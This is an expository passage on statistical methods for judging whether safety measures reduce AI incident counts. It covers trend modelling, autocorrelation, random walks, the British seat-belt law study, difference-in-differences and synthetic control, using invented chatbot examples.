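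Researchers usually read the change-of-slope term as an effect that grows or fades, but Bottomley and colleagues warn that it could equally represent a curved trend.

Dropping the term only partly protects against a false step. If the supposed law takes effect at the midpoint, the false step is just −0.5, because the line's errors on either side nearly cancel. Moving the law to the seventh quarter produces a false step of +4.1, with a t-statistic of 2.8, so a law that really prevented 4 incidents a quarter from that date would appear to have no effect. The problem disappears on a logarithmic scale because the logarithms of these counts lie exactly on a straight line.

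The logarithmic model makes the opposite mistake when incidents grow by a fixed number per quarter. Suppose quarterly counts rise from 10 to 24 in steps of two, again with no safety measure affecting them. A model of constant percentage growth fitted to the first four quarters predicts 97 incidents for the last four, but the actual total is 84, so a law that had no effect would appear to have prevented 13 incidents. Any slowdown in percentage growth produces the same error, for instance when most people who want a product already have it.

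The early data may not be enough to tell the two shapes apart. The constant-growth curve is within 0.2 of each of the first four counts, a difference too small to detect in real data. By the eighth quarter, the curve reaches 30 incidents, while the straight line reaches 24.

### Poisson and negative binomial variance

The Poisson model assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean. When 16 incidents are expected, the standard deviation is 4, which is as large as the whole drop in the example. A Poisson regression on the eight quarters therefore gives a wide 95% confidence interval, from a 63% reduction to a 60% increase. The trend term removed the bias, but 120 incidents are too few to show whether the measure helped.

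Real counts usually vary more than this, a problem called overdispersion. AI incidents are likely to be overdispersed because they are not independent of one another: one faulty update can harm many people in a month, and one prominent story can send reporters looking for more. The negative binomial model allows for the extra variation with the formula

variance = mean + mean²/r

A smaller r means more variation. With r = 10 and a mean of 16, the variance is 41.6 instead of 16, and the standard deviation is 6.4 instead of 4. A simpler correction, quasi-Poisson, leaves the estimates unchanged and multiplies every standard error by the square root of the observed ratio of variance to mean.

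Correcting for overdispersion can greatly increase standard errors. Lopez Bernal and colleagues estimated that Italy's ban on smoking in public places reduced hospital admissions for acute coronary events by 11%, with an interval from 7.5% to 14%. After they corrected for overdispersion, the interval ran from 5% to 16%, about 1.7 times as wide. In *Changes in antibiotic prophylaxis prescribing and infective endocarditis admissions*, a study of dental guidance in England and Scotland, the ratio of variance to mean was between 1.4 and 7.0 for hospital admissions but between 118 and 1,356 for prescriptions. At a ratio of 118, Poisson standard errors are about 11 times too small.

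The choice of correction also affects the estimate and its interval. *Temporal changes in auditory adverse event reporting* examines voluntary reports of hearing problems in the US vaccine reporting system around the arrival of COVID-19 vaccines, with the total number of reports as the offset. The quasi-Poisson model gives a 7.1-fold immediate increase, with an interval from 1.6 to 31, while the negative binomial model gives a 5.6-fold increase, with an interval from 3.3 to 9.6. Both models show an increase in the reporting rate, which could occur without an increase in hearing problems.

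### Correcting for autocorrelation in short series

Even after the analyst removes the right trend, the remaining errors may be autocorrelated. The estimated step is still correct on average, but ordinary least squares makes its standard error too small. If the autocorrelation between successive months is 0.5, an average over 48 months is about as precise as an average over 16 independent months.

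Common methods correct for autocorrelation in different ways. The Newey–West method keeps the ordinary estimate and enlarges its standard error according to how strongly each month's error correlates with earlier ones, up to a chosen number of months back. The Prais–Winsten method estimates the correlation between successive errors, subtracts that fraction of the previous month's value from every variable, and refits the regression. ARMA models describe the errors with several parameters, so each error can depend on more than one earlier error. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) estimates the autocorrelation while accounting for the degrees of freedom used to estimate the trend and the step.

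In *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021) tested these methods on simulated series of 6 to 100 points, with 10,000 series for each of 800 combinations of length, effect and autocorrelation. On average, every method estimated the step and the change of slope correctly, but all of them underestimated autocorrelation in short series, so the confidence intervals were generally too narrow.

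In series of fewer than about 12 points, the corrections did more harm than good, so Turner and colleagues recommend ordinary least squares despite its faults. For longer series they prefer REML. They set a minimum of 24 points, so the eight quarters in the example are too few. With 24 points, about 95% of the 95% confidence intervals from REML with a further small-sample adjustment contained the true effect, unless autocorrelation was very strong.

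Testing for autocorrelation is not a reliable way to decide whether to correct for it. The Durbin–Watson statistic is a useful warning sign with random walks, but it often misses milder autocorrelation. Turner and colleagues simulated series with 48 points and an autocorrelation of 0.2, and found that the test detected the autocorrelation in 7% of simulations, was inconclusive in 30% and wrongly indicated none in 63%.

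Bottomley and colleagues simulated 20 patterns of autocorrelation that lasted up to three periods. None of the methods reached the intended 95% coverage in series of 20 or 50 points:

| Method | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| Prais–Winsten | 88.0% |
| Ordinary least squares | 84.3% |
| ARMA, chosen by a statistical criterion | 80.8% |
| Newey–West | 74.3% |
| The model that generated the errors | 65.2% |

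The correct model did worst because short series contain too little information to estimate its three autocorrelation parameters, whereas Prais–Winsten has only one. Bottomley and colleagues recommend Prais–Winsten over ARMA and Newey–West, but for series shorter than 20 points they suggest either REML with the small-sample adjustment or no correction. This is close to Turner and colleagues' advice.

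The choice of method can decide whether a real study reports an effect. Turner and colleagues reanalysed a hospital's use of bleach against the infection *C. difficile*, with 10 months of data before the change and 24 after. The estimated drop in infections hardly varied between methods, but its p-value ranged from 0.002 with Newey–West to 0.095 with adjusted REML. Bottomley and colleagues estimated that a vaccine reduced severe pneumonia in Kenyan children by about 27% with every method. The confidence interval excluded zero with ordinary least squares, Newey–West and ARMA, but just included it with Prais–Winsten, even though there were 155 months of data.

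These simulations used continuous data with normally distributed noise, so their results may not hold for monthly counts of three or four incidents. For counts, Stockton and colleagues include the logarithms of earlier counts in the regression, which makes each expected count depend on the counts just before it.

A longer series can make confidence intervals less reliable. Linden (2026), in *Multiple-group (Controlled) Interrupted Time Series Analysis with Higher-Order Autoregressive Errors*, simulated one treated series and four comparison series, with errors so persistent that they behaved almost like a random walk. The coverage of Newey–West intervals for the change in slope fell from about 80% with 10 periods to between 45% and 50% with 100. With 100 periods, the method also reported an effect in more than half of the simulations that had none. Prais–Winsten kept its coverage above 90%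 but missed many real effects. In the hardest case, it detected a 25% increase in slope only about 60% of the time, even with 100 periods.

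## Trends that are not a fixed line

The trend terms in the previous section assume that incident counts follow a fixed line. If the counts follow a random walk instead, subtracting a line can mislead, and the analyst needs other methods.

### One shock in two kinds of trend

Suppose a database records 100 incidents in January, the count normally rises by 2 a month, and an unusual event adds 10 incidents in March, bringing that month's count to 114. The expected count for April is 106 if the trend is deterministic, because the event has no lasting effect, but 116 if the trend is stochastic, because the count keeps rising from March's higher level.

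| Trend | January | February | March | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 100 | 102 | 114 | 106 | 108 | 110 |
| Stochastic | 100 | 102 | 114 | 116 | 118 | 120 |

Writing e_t for the shock in month t, the two equations are:

- Deterministic: Y_t = a + bt + e_t
- Stochastic: Y_t = Y_{t−1} + b + e_t

The stochastic equation describes a random walk with a steady drift of b.

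The choice between a deterministic trend and a random walk determines how far an analyst can trust the counterfactual. Suppose the monthly shocks have a standard deviation of 5 incidents and the slope is known. Two years after a law takes effect, a forecast from the deterministic trend has a 95% margin of about ±10 incidents. Under the random walk, 24 monthly shocks have accumulated, so the standard deviation is 5 × √24 ≈ 24.5 and the margin is about ±48. A count 30 below the forecast would be strong evidence of an effect under the deterministic trend but unremarkable under the random walk.

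### Fitting a line to a random walk

If the trend is a fixed function of time, regression on time is the right way to remove it. *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series* (Nelson and Kang, 1981) shows that if the series is a random walk instead, the residuals appear to follow a cycle with a period of about 0.83 of the record's length. The cycle would last about 40 months in 48 months of data, and about 80 months in 96. The length of a real cycle would not depend on how much data an analyst had collected, so the pattern comes from the detrending.

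The cycle appears because a least-squares line passes through the middle of the data. A random walk moves slowly, so it tends to stay on one side of the line for a long stretch, cross it, and later cross back. A safety measure introduced near the top of the cycle will seem to have reduced incidents.

Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, found that a straight line appears to explain about 44% of the variation in a random walk with no drift, whatever the length of the record. The usual tests find a trend far too often, and a standard correction for autocorrelation only partly fixes this. Unrelated random walks also remain spuriously correlated after detrending, so removing a linear trend from both incidents and AI laws would not eliminate the false positives that Granger and Newbold found.

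They also report that the residuals vary only about 14% as much as the original series, which makes the detrended data look more precise than they are. An analyst might test for an effect by fitting a regression with a trend term and a step at the midpoint. If the count is a random walk whose shocks have a standard deviation of σ, and no measure had any effect, the estimated step has a true standard deviation of about σ√(2T/15) after T months. Ordinary least squares gives a standard error of about 0.97σ regardless of T, which is too small by a factor of about √(T/7), or 2.6 for 48 months and 3.7 for 96. With 48 months, the analyst would find a significant step roughly two times in five.

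*Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis* (1988) supplied the mathematical theory behind such simulations. It shows that standard F tests distinguish poorly between the two kinds of trend. The Durbin–Watson statistic is a valuable guide because, in a long record, it is close to zero for a detrended random walk.

### Differencing

Differencing replaces each value with its change from the previous one. For the eight quarterly counts in the previous section, 10, 12, 14, 16, 14, 16, 18 and 20, it works as follows:

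1. Subtract each count from the next, which gives +2, +2, +2, −2, +2, +2 and +2.
2. Difference the intervention variable D in the same way. It was 0 for four quarters and 1 for four, so it becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0.
3. Regress the changes in the count on the changes in D, with a constant. The constant is 2, the normal quarterly growth, and the coefficient on D is −2 − 2 = −4.

Differencing gives the same estimate as the regression with a trend term, but the estimate now comes from a single quarter. The count fell once and stayed lower for a year, so the differenced series shows the drop only in the quarter when it began.

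Differencing also changes the shape of other effects. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) illustrate a change of slope with a series that rises by one unit at a time to 12, then by two at a time to 28. Differencing turns this series into ones followed by twos.

| Effect on the count | Effect on the differenced count |
|---|---|
| A lasting drop | One negative pulse |
| A drop that lasts one month | A negative pulse, then an equal positive one |
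| Slower growth from then on | A lasting drop |

Differencing suits a random walk because each change contains only one new shock, but it cannot make the estimate of a lasting drop precise. If the monthly shocks have a standard deviation of 5 incidents, the standard error of that estimate is about 5 incidents even with decades of data, because a random shock in the month the measure begins would look exactly like an effect. An estimate of slower growth does become more precise over time, because every later month contributes to it.

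If the trend is a fixed line, differencing adds noise. Each change equals b + e_t − e_{t−1}, which contains two months' noise instead of one, so the noise variance doubles. Neighbouring changes also have a correlation of −0.5, because an unusually high month produces a large rise followed by a large fall. For the city with 48 months of data and a noise standard deviation of 5, differencing raises the standard error of a step at the midpoint from 2.9 to about 7.2.

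When incident counts grow by a percentage, analysts should use differences of logarithms, which approximate the growth rate. The logarithm is undefined for a month with no incidents, which is common for rare kinds of harm. Like a trend term, differencing does not remove a confounder that jumps in the same month as the safety measure.

### Cointegration

Differencing also discards information about levels, and that information is sometimes useful. Suppose a chatbot's use follows a random walk, and its users hold 20, 23, 22, 26 and 29 million conversations in five successive months. Each million conversations leads to roughly 3 incidents, and the database records 61, 68, 67, 77 and 88 incidents in those months. Both series wander, but incidents minus three times the number of conversations in millions gives 1, −1, 1, −1 and 1.

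Two series are cointegrated if each has a stochastic trend but some weighted combination of them does not. Robert Engle and Clive Granger formalised the idea in 1987. Cointegration is the exception to the rule against regressing one random walk on another. The rule exists because the regression's errors are themselves a random walk when the series are unrelated, and more data does not bring the estimate closer to zero. With cointegrated series, the errors keep returning to a stable average, and the estimate approaches the true ratio between the series. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of observations, instead of the 1/√T of an ordinary regression.

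An error-correction model uses both the changes and the levels. It regresses this month's change in incidents on this month's change in conversations and on the gap between last month's incidents and three per million conversations. A regression on the changes alone would omit that gap and could give a biased estimate.

The usual test for cointegration regresses one series on the other and checks whether the errors form a random walk. The test needs stricter thresholds than one on raw data, because least squares chooses the weights that make the errors as small as possible.

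The condition is demanding for AI incidents because, by the three-factor identity, incidents and exposure can be cointegrated with a stable ratio only if harm per use and the share of incidents recorded do not wander. Press attention, which affects the share recorded, may well wander. A successful safeguard would also break the relation. If incidents fell from 3 per million uses to 2, the old combination (incidents minus 3 per million uses) would drift away from zero as use grew, and a test that assumes a constant ratio might detect no relation.

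Cointegration does not identify a cause either. AI adoption could give incidents and the running total of AI laws the same stochastic trend. The two would then be cointegrated even if none of the laws affected incidents.

### Testing for a random walk

Analysts often use a statistical test to decide whether to detrend or difference. The Dickey–Fuller test asks whether a count tends to return to its trend. It regresses each month's change on the previous month's level:

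ΔY_t = a + bt + δY_{t−1} + e_t

If δ is −0.3, a count that is 10 above its line will on average lose 3 of those 10 the next month. If δ is zero, the count has no tendency to return to the line and follows a random walk with drift. Statisticians say such a series has a unit root. The test's null hypothesis is that δ is zero. With a trend term and about 50 observations, the test rejects it if the t-statistic is below about −3.5. The threshold is so strict because a random walk appears to return to a line fitted through it.

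The KPSS test, named after Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin, starts from the opposite null hypothesis, that the count varies around a fixed trend. The analyst fits a line and adds up the residuals month by month. If the count keeps returning to the line, positive and negative residuals cancel and the running total stays small. A large running total is evidence of a stochastic trend.

Because the null hypotheses are opposites, using both tests gives four possible results:

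| Dickey–Fuller | KPSS | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects | Does not reject | Evidence for a fixed trend |
| Does not reject | Rejects | Evidence for a stochastic trend |
| Does not reject | Does not reject | Too little information to decide |
| Rejects | Rejects | Neither simple model fits |

Short records often lead to the third row. If a count closes 10% of the gap to its trend each month, it takes more than six months to close half the gap, so two years of data cover fewer than four such periods. A random walk could easily produce the same record. Failing to reject a random walk in a short series is therefore weak evidence that the series is one.

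A lasting change in the trend can mislead the Dickey–Fuller and KPSS tests in the same direction. If a law permanently halves incidents, the count undergoes one large permanent shock, like the shocks in a random walk. The Dickey–Fuller test then tends not to reject a random walk, and the KPSS test tends to reject a fixed trend, even if the count returned promptly to a line both before and after the law. An analyst who trusts these results will difference the data and may lose the precision needed to detect the law's effect.

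Analysts can avoid this by testing only the months before the intervention, though that shortens an already short series. They can also use versions of the tests that allow for a break on a known date.

### Levels and slopes that change gradually

Structural time series models avoid a forced choice between a fixed line and a random walk. A basic model of monthly incidents has three equations:

- count = level + seasonal effect + cD + noise
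- level = last month's level + last month's slope + shock to the level
- slope = last month's slope + shock to the slope

Noise affects only one month, while a shock to the level is permanent and a shock to the slope changes all later growth. The analyst estimates how large each kind of shock usually is. If the level and slope shocks are both zero, the model becomes a regression with a linear trend. If there is no noise or seasonal effect and the slope is constant, the model becomes a random walk with drift.

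An algorithm called the Kalman filter updates the level each month. Suppose the forecast is 100 incidents and the database records 110. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 and shocks to the level have a standard deviation of 1.8, the filter treats about 30% of the 10-incident difference as a permanent change and raises the level to 103. If the counts stay near 110, the level moves most of the way there within a few months.

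The coefficient c measures a sudden change that is too large to attribute to the usual shocks. Because the level can drift, months near the intervention are more informative than distant ones. For 48 months of data with these shocks and a constant slope, the standard error of a step at the midpoint is about 4.6 incidents, and a longer record cannot reduce it below about 4.3.

### Britain's seat-belt law

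The best-known use of such a model in safety research is in Harvey and Durbin's *The effects of seat belt legislation on British road casualties* (1986). Drivers and front-seat passengers in cars and light vans had to wear seat belts from 31 January 1983, initially for a three-year trial. The Department of Transport commissioned the two statisticians to assess the results independently before Parliament decided whether to keep the law.

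Harvey and Durbin's study of the British seat belt law analysed monthly casualties for each category of road user with a structural model. It compared this model with ARIMA models, which difference a series and then describe the autocorrelation that remains. A related data set, described in R Documentation's *UKDriverDeaths*, runs from 1969 to 1984, with 14 years of data before the law and 23 months after it. It includes casualties in the front and rear seats, the distance driven, the price of petrol and a variable that is 0 before the law and 1 afterwards.

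A step was a sensible shape for the effect of the seat belt law. According to *Seat Belts*, Hansard's record of the House of Commons debate, the share of drivers and front-seat passengers wearing belts had never exceeded 40% before the law and rose immediately to around 95% after it. Few AI safeguards have a measured change in compliance as large or as sudden.

Blakemore, in *Trial Goes Full Circle*, quotes the estimates for people killed or seriously injured:

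| Road users | Covered by the law | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Car drivers | Yes | −23% |
| Drivers of light goods vehicles | Yes | −20% |
| Rear-seat passengers | No | +3% |
| Pedestrians | No | −0.5% |
| Cyclists | No | +5% |

None of the three changes for people the law did not cover was statistically significant. A separate government study, *Road Casualties in Great Britain During the First Year with Seat-Belt Legislation*, also found clear reductions among drivers after allowing for trends, seasons and possible effects of traffic.

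Rear-seat passengers served as a comparison series because they travelled in the same cars, on the same roads and in the same weather, but did not have to wear belts. If better roads or less driving had caused the fall among drivers, rear-seat casualties should have fallen too. Relative to rear-seat passengers, driver casualties fell by about 25% (0.77/1.03 ≈ 0.75).

This check was particularly useful because the belt law was not the only change that year. TRL, a transport research organisation, points out that the Transport Act that introduced it also changed the rules for learner motorcyclists and the law on drink-driving. A structural model of driver casualties cannot separate the effects of measures that start together. But less drunk driving should also have protected rear-seat passengers and pedestrians, and their casualties barely changed.

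One weakness of the comparison is that some passengers may have changed seats, as the government suggested in a House of Lords debate (Hansard, 1986). If people moved to the back to avoid wearing a belt, rear-seat casualties would rise and front-seat casualties would fall without anyone becoming safer. This would not affect the 23% figure for drivers, who could not move to the back, but it would affect the figure relative to rear-seat passengers.

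Deaths were harder to explain than serious injuries. Harvey and Durbin called the sharp rise in rear-seat deaths an "unexplained mystery", and found strong evidence that cars had killed substantially more cyclists. The geographer John Adams, who maintains in *Seat belt legislation and the Isles Report* that no country has shown that its belt law saved lives, argued that drivers who feel protected take more risks and so endanger others. Harvey and Durbin were reluctant to accept this explanation for the rear-seat deaths because riskier driving should also have increased serious injuries, which they did not find. If Adams was right, however, the law affected rear-seat passengers, so they were not a valid comparison series.

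The evidence is therefore strong that the law reduced the combined number of deaths and serious injuries among drivers, but weaker on its net effect on deaths among all road users. The structural model accounted for the drifting trend, but it could not explain the changes among the other groups.

A comparison series can also help estimate the stochastic trend. In a discussion of *Assessing the Impact of Speed-Limit Increases on Fatal Interstate Crashes*, Harvey modelled crashes on American roads with a raised speed limit alongside crashes on roads without one. The permanent shocks to the levels of the two series had a correlation of 0.90, so the comparison roads could account for 81% of their variance. He estimated that the higher limit increased crashes by 18%. The t-statistic was 4.35, which was higher than without the comparison roads.

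### Curves, splines and break dates

Analysts can also make a deterministic trend more flexible. A quadratic term adds a multiple of t², so growth can steadily speed up or slow down. A spline joins curves at dates called knots and allows more bends. A break lets the level or slope change on a particular date. For example, the OECD's incident monitor adopted its current method of classifying news in November 2024, so an analyst could let the level of the trend in its counts change then.

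The date of a break should come from outside knowledge. If an analyst tries every month and keeps the best-fitting one, some break will usually look significant by chance. After such a search, the t-statistic for a change in one coefficient needs to exceed about 3 instead of 2.

Each addition also makes the intervention harder to distinguish from the trend, especially when the measure is recent. If the city's measure starts in month 41 of 48, the standard error of the step is 2.5 with a linear trend and 3.7 with a quadratic term added.

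Curves are also unreliable for projecting pre-intervention data forward. With quarterly counts of 10, 12, 14 and 16, a straight line and a quadratic both forecast 24 for the eighth quarter. One more incident in the fourth quarter raises the line's forecast to 25.9 and the quadratic's to 33.2.

### How a trend can absorb the effect

A flexible trend is most likely to hide an intervention that takes effect gradually. Suppose incidents would have continued to rise by 2 a quarter, but a law prevents 1 in the fifth quarter, 2 in the sixth, 3 in the seventh and 4 in the eighth. The counts for the eight quarters are 10, 12, 14, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20, and the law has prevented 10 incidents in total.

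Fitting a quadratic trend and a step gives an estimated step of only −0.5, or 2 incidents prevented over the year. The curve accounts for the other 8 by including the slowdown in the trend. The fitted values are within 0.2 of every count, so with any realistic noise the data could not show whether the law slowed the growth or growth would have slowed anyway.

A structural model can also absorb the law's effect into its trend if the slope is free to change. Several small downward shocks to the slope can reproduce the effect, leaving little for the intervention term to explain. If the analyst estimates the usual size of those shocks from the whole record, the law's effect also inflates that estimate.

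An offset for exposure leaves out any benefit that comes from reduced use. Road-safety researchers have good reason to include exposure, which *On statistical interference in time series analysis* describes as the inevitable primary risk factor. But the omitted benefit can be large. Suppose a chatbot would have had 20 million conversations and 20 incidents in a quarter, but a new age limit cuts conversations to 12 million. If the incident rate per conversation also falls by 10%, there are 10.8 incidents. The age limit has reduced incidents by 46%, but a model that adjusts for the actual number of conversations estimates only the 10% reduction in the rate.

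To estimate the total effect while allowing for growth in AI use, the analyst needs to project how many conversations there would have been without the age limit. That projection is another counterfactual and requires its own assumption about the trend.

### Choosing between flexible and simple trends

A simple trend is easiest to justify when the record is short. A straight line has few coefficients to estimate, is easy to specify before looking at the outcome, and absorbs less of a gradual intervention effect than a flexible trend does. A flexible trend is useful because AI adoption and press attention need not follow a straight line, even on a logarithmic scale. With a rigid trend, an ordinary change in either can be mistaken for an effect of the intervention, with a confidence interval that is much too narrow.

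For the city with 48 months of data, a noise standard deviation of 5 and a measure at the midpoint, flexibility has this cost:

| Method | Standard error of the step | Smallest step detectable 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No trend | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Straight line | 2.9 | 8.1 |
| Cubic curve | 3.9 | 10.8 |
| Drifting level | 4.6 | 12.9 |
| Differencing | 7.2 | 20.2 |

The drifting-level row includes permanent shocks with a standard deviation of 1.8, while the other rows assume that the chosen trend is correct and the noise is independent. If those permanent shocks are real, the standard errors for the first three methods are too small.

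When an intervention takes full effect on one date, a drifting level is usually a safer choice than a fixed line, provided the record is long enough to estimate it. A slowly changing trend cannot easily absorb a sudden drop, so an effect that still appears is more credible. When an intervention works over months or years, the conclusion depends mainly on how much the analyst lets the trend bend, and a single incident series provides little evidence about how much it should.

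## Comparison series and tests of the trend assumption

A comparison series shares the trend but should not respond to the intervention, so analysts can use it to observe the trend rather than guess it. They must instead assume that the two series would have kept moving together without the intervention.

### Difference-in-differences

Suppose chatbots A and B have similar users, and A adds a safeguard that B does not have. These monthly averages, like all the figures for chatbots in this section, are invented:

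| Chatbot | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (safeguard) | 40 | 54 | +14 |
| B (no safeguard) | 30 | 50 | +20 |

The difference-in-differences formula subtracts one change from the other:

effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before) = 14 − 20 = −6

If A had risen by 20 incidents a month, as B did, it would have reached 60. It reached 54, so the safeguard prevented 6 incidents a month, even though A's count went up.

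The formula depends on the parallel trends assumption. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, define it in terms of Y(0), the count a product would have without the intervention:

E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | A] = E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | B]

B's records supply the right-hand side, but the left-hand side is a counterfactual.

The two chatbots don't need to have the same number of incidents. If A always has 10 more because its users are younger, the 10 cancels in the subtraction. But a confounder that changes over time does not cancel. For example, A might open in several new countries in the month it adds the safeguard.

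The formula also requires that the safeguard have no effect before it starts. If A announces it early and some abusive users leave at once, A's "before" average might be 40 when it would otherwise have been 43. The formula then gives a counterfactual of 60 instead of the correct 63, and the analyst misses 3 of the 9 incidents prevented.

### A separate effect for each month

With monthly data, the analyst can write the comparison as a regression:

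Y_it = α_i + φ_t + βD_it + e_it

Here α_i is the usual level of product i, and φ_t is an effect for month t that all the products share. D_it is 1 when product i has the safeguard and 0 otherwise, so β is the safeguard's effect. Suppose A adds its safeguard at the start of the fourth month:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 34 | 31 | 37 | 34 | 42 |
| B | 20 | 24 | 21 | 33 | 30 | 38 |
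| A minus B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The regression gives β = −6. Relative to the first month, the month effects are 0, +4, +1, +13, +10 and +18. These don't follow a straight line or smooth curve, but the regression can fit a shared trend of any shape because each month has its own coefficient. Fitting a straight line and a step to A alone would give an estimated effect of +1.5, because the shared jump in month 4 hides the safeguard's benefit.

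With only two products, the regression is equivalent to comparing the average gap between them before and after the safeguard. The gap contains noise from both products, but any noise they share cancels. In the earlier example of 48 months with a noise standard deviation of 5, the standard error of the estimated step at the midpoint was 2.9 with a straight-line trend. If B's noise is as large as A's and unrelated to it, the standard error of the difference-in-differences estimate is 2.0, so the comparison series gives a more precise estimate without requiring the trend to be straight.

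Comparing incident counts for two products removes a stochastic trend only if both products share it. If each product's count follows its own random walk, so does the difference between them, and an analyst who compares the average difference before and after the safeguard will get the same false positives as with any random walk.

A study of one chatbot also lacks the many independent cases that the usual standard errors require. Roth and colleagues warn that standard methods can perform poorly when few groups receive a measure. One alternative is to repeat the calculation for every comparison product, as if each had adopted the safeguard, and check whether the chatbot's estimate is unusually large. With nine comparison products, the p-value can't be lower than 1 in 10, even if the chatbot's estimate is the largest.

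### Incidents or percentages

Two series that are parallel in incident counts are generally not parallel in percentage terms. Suppose a large chatbot goes from 100 incidents to 130 after adding a safeguard, while a small one without it goes from 20 to 40. If the large chatbot would otherwise have risen by the same number of incidents as the small one, it would have reached 120, so the safeguard seems to have added 10 incidents. If it would otherwise have risen by the same percentage, it would have reached 200, so the safeguard seems to have prevented 35% of incidents.

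Roth and colleagues explain that the choice of scale matters except under strict conditions, such as random assignment of the safety measure. For AI incidents, percentages are usually the more natural choice, as they are with a single series. Choosing a comparison product of similar size also helps, because the two scales give the same counterfactual when both products start from the same count.

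### Synthetic control

Often no single product resembles the one with the safeguard. Synthetic control, which Alberto Abadie and colleagues developed, builds a comparison from a weighted average of several. Suppose chatbot A adds its safeguard at the start of the fifth quarter and two others never do:

| Quarter | A | B | C | 0.6 × B + 0.4 × C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 10 | 20 | 14 |
| 2 | 18 | 12 | 27 | 18 |
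| 3 | 20 | 16 | 26 | 20 |
| 4 | 25 | 17 | 37 | 25 |
| 5 | 22 | 20 | 40 | 28 |

The weighted average of B and C matches A in every quarter before the safeguard, although neither series follows A closely on its own. In the fifth quarter the average is 28 and A's count is 22, so the estimated effect is −6.

In Abadie's method the weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so the synthetic series always lies between the highest and lowest of its components. The method therefore cannot match the raw counts of a chatbot with more incidents than any of its rivals. Using incidents per million conversations may solve this if the companies publish how many conversations they handle. With 20 candidate products and only eight quarters before the intervention, some weighted mix of products may also fit the past closely by chance, without sharing the causes of the trend.

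### Bayesian structural time series

*Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models* (Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues, 2015) combines comparison series with the kind of structural model that Harvey and Durbin used for seat belts. The researchers, who worked at Google, wanted to measure the effect of advertising campaigns. They objected that ordinary difference-in-differences treats autocorrelated data as independent and usually compares only two points in time, so it doesn't show how an effect develops.

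The model has three inputs. The first is the affected series before the intervention, which provides its level, slope and seasonal pattern. The second is a set of comparison series, such as sales of the same product in another region. The third is prior knowledge about the model's parameters, for instance from earlier studies.

The analysis then proceeds as follows:

1. The analyst fits the model to the period before the intervention. A "spike-and-slab" prior gives every comparison series some probability of having a weight of exactly zero and spreads the rest over other values.
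2. The model averages over many possible sets of comparison series instead of committing to one. Unlike Abadie's weights, these can be negative and need not add up to 1.
3. The analyst enters the values of the comparison series after the intervention, and the model produces a probability distribution for the counterfactual in each later month.
4. Subtracting the counterfactual from the recorded count gives a distribution for the effect.

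If the model forecasts 60 incidents with a 95% interval from 50 to 70, and the database records 54, the 95% interval for the effect runs from −16 to +4 incidents. The data are compatible with a large benefit or a small harm.

The intervals widen with time, as they do in a random-walk forecast. In a simulation by Brodersen and colleagues, the intervention had a real effect, but after about five months the interval for the cumulative effect included zero. They also warn that a freely drifting slope can make long-range intervals implausibly wide, and offer a version of the model in which the slope tends to return to a long-run average.

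The intervention must not affect the comparison series, and their relation to the affected series must stay the same afterwards. Incident data could easily violate the second condition. Suppose chatbot B's incident count predicted chatbot A's well while the same newspapers covered both. If A then becomes the market leader and reporters concentrate on it, the weights estimated from the earlier period will forecast too few incidents for A and make its safeguard look less effective than it is.

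### Unequal trends and delayed effects

The simplest reason a comparison fails is that one product was already growing faster than the other. Analysts can look for a product with a more similar user base or history, but matching on recent incident counts can bias the result. Suppose A averages 40 incidents a month and B averages 30, with no trend in either. If an analyst picks B because it happened to record 40 last month, B will probably fall back towards 30, and A's safeguard will seem to have caused 10 extra incidents a month.

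Another remedy is to give each product its own straight-line trend, but this can absorb a gradual effect, just as a flexible trend can in a single series. Take the gap between A and B, and suppose it was steady for four quarters before A's safeguard:

| Change in the gap in the four quarters after the safeguard | True average effect | Estimate with a separate trend for each product |
|---|---|---|
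| −2, −4, −6, −8 | −5 | −1 |
| −8, −6, −4, −2 | −5 | −9 |

In the first row, the regression attributes most of the improvement to the product trend. In the second, the safeguard works immediately and then wears off. The regression treats this fading as an upward trend in A's incidents, so its estimate exceeds even the safeguard's largest actual benefit.

Researchers studying American divorce laws faced this problem. Between 1970 and 1985, most states stopped requiring mutual consent and allowed one spouse to end a marriage, and the national divorce rate more than doubled after 1965, according to Friedberg's (1998) *Did Unilateral Divorce Raise Divorce Rates?*. Her study compared states over time with a separate trend for each state. Wolfers (2006), in *Did Unilateral Divorce Laws Raise Divorce Rates?*, argued that evidence of large effects came from failing to model how the response changed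 over time. When he allowed for this, he found that divorce rose sharply after the laws changed but the rise had largely reversed within a decade.

Estimating a separate effect for each year after a law keeps the trend terms from absorbing the response, but it did not settle how unilateral divorce laws affected divorce rates. In *The Fragility of Estimated Effects of Unilateral Divorce Laws on Divorce Rates*, Lee and Solon (2011) varied the estimation method and the functional form, called Wolfers's results "extremely fragile", and concluded that the laws' impact remained unclear.

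### Staggered adoption

Companies often adopt similar safeguards at different times. A single regression on all the companies can misestimate the safeguards' effect even if the trends are parallel. Suppose company A adds a safeguard in the second quarter and company B adds it in the third. Without it, each would have had 20 incidents every quarter. The safeguard prevents 2 incidents in its first quarter of use and 8 in its second.

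| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 18 |

The regression with product and quarter effects gives +1, which wrongly implies that the safeguard caused incidents when it only prevented them. This estimate is the average of two comparisons. Between the first and second quarters, A fell by 2 while B stayed level, which correctly gives −2. Between the second and third, B fell by 2 while A fell by 6, which gives +4. The second comparison is wrong because it uses A as the comparison product while A's own safeguard is still taking effect.

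Economists call these "forbidden comparisons". Roth and colleagues recommend methods that compare each adopter only with products that have not yet adopted the measure, then average the results using weights the analyst chooses. In the example, only the first comparison is valid. Once B adopts the safeguard, no comparison product remains, so the safeguard's later effects cannot be measured.

### Spillover between products

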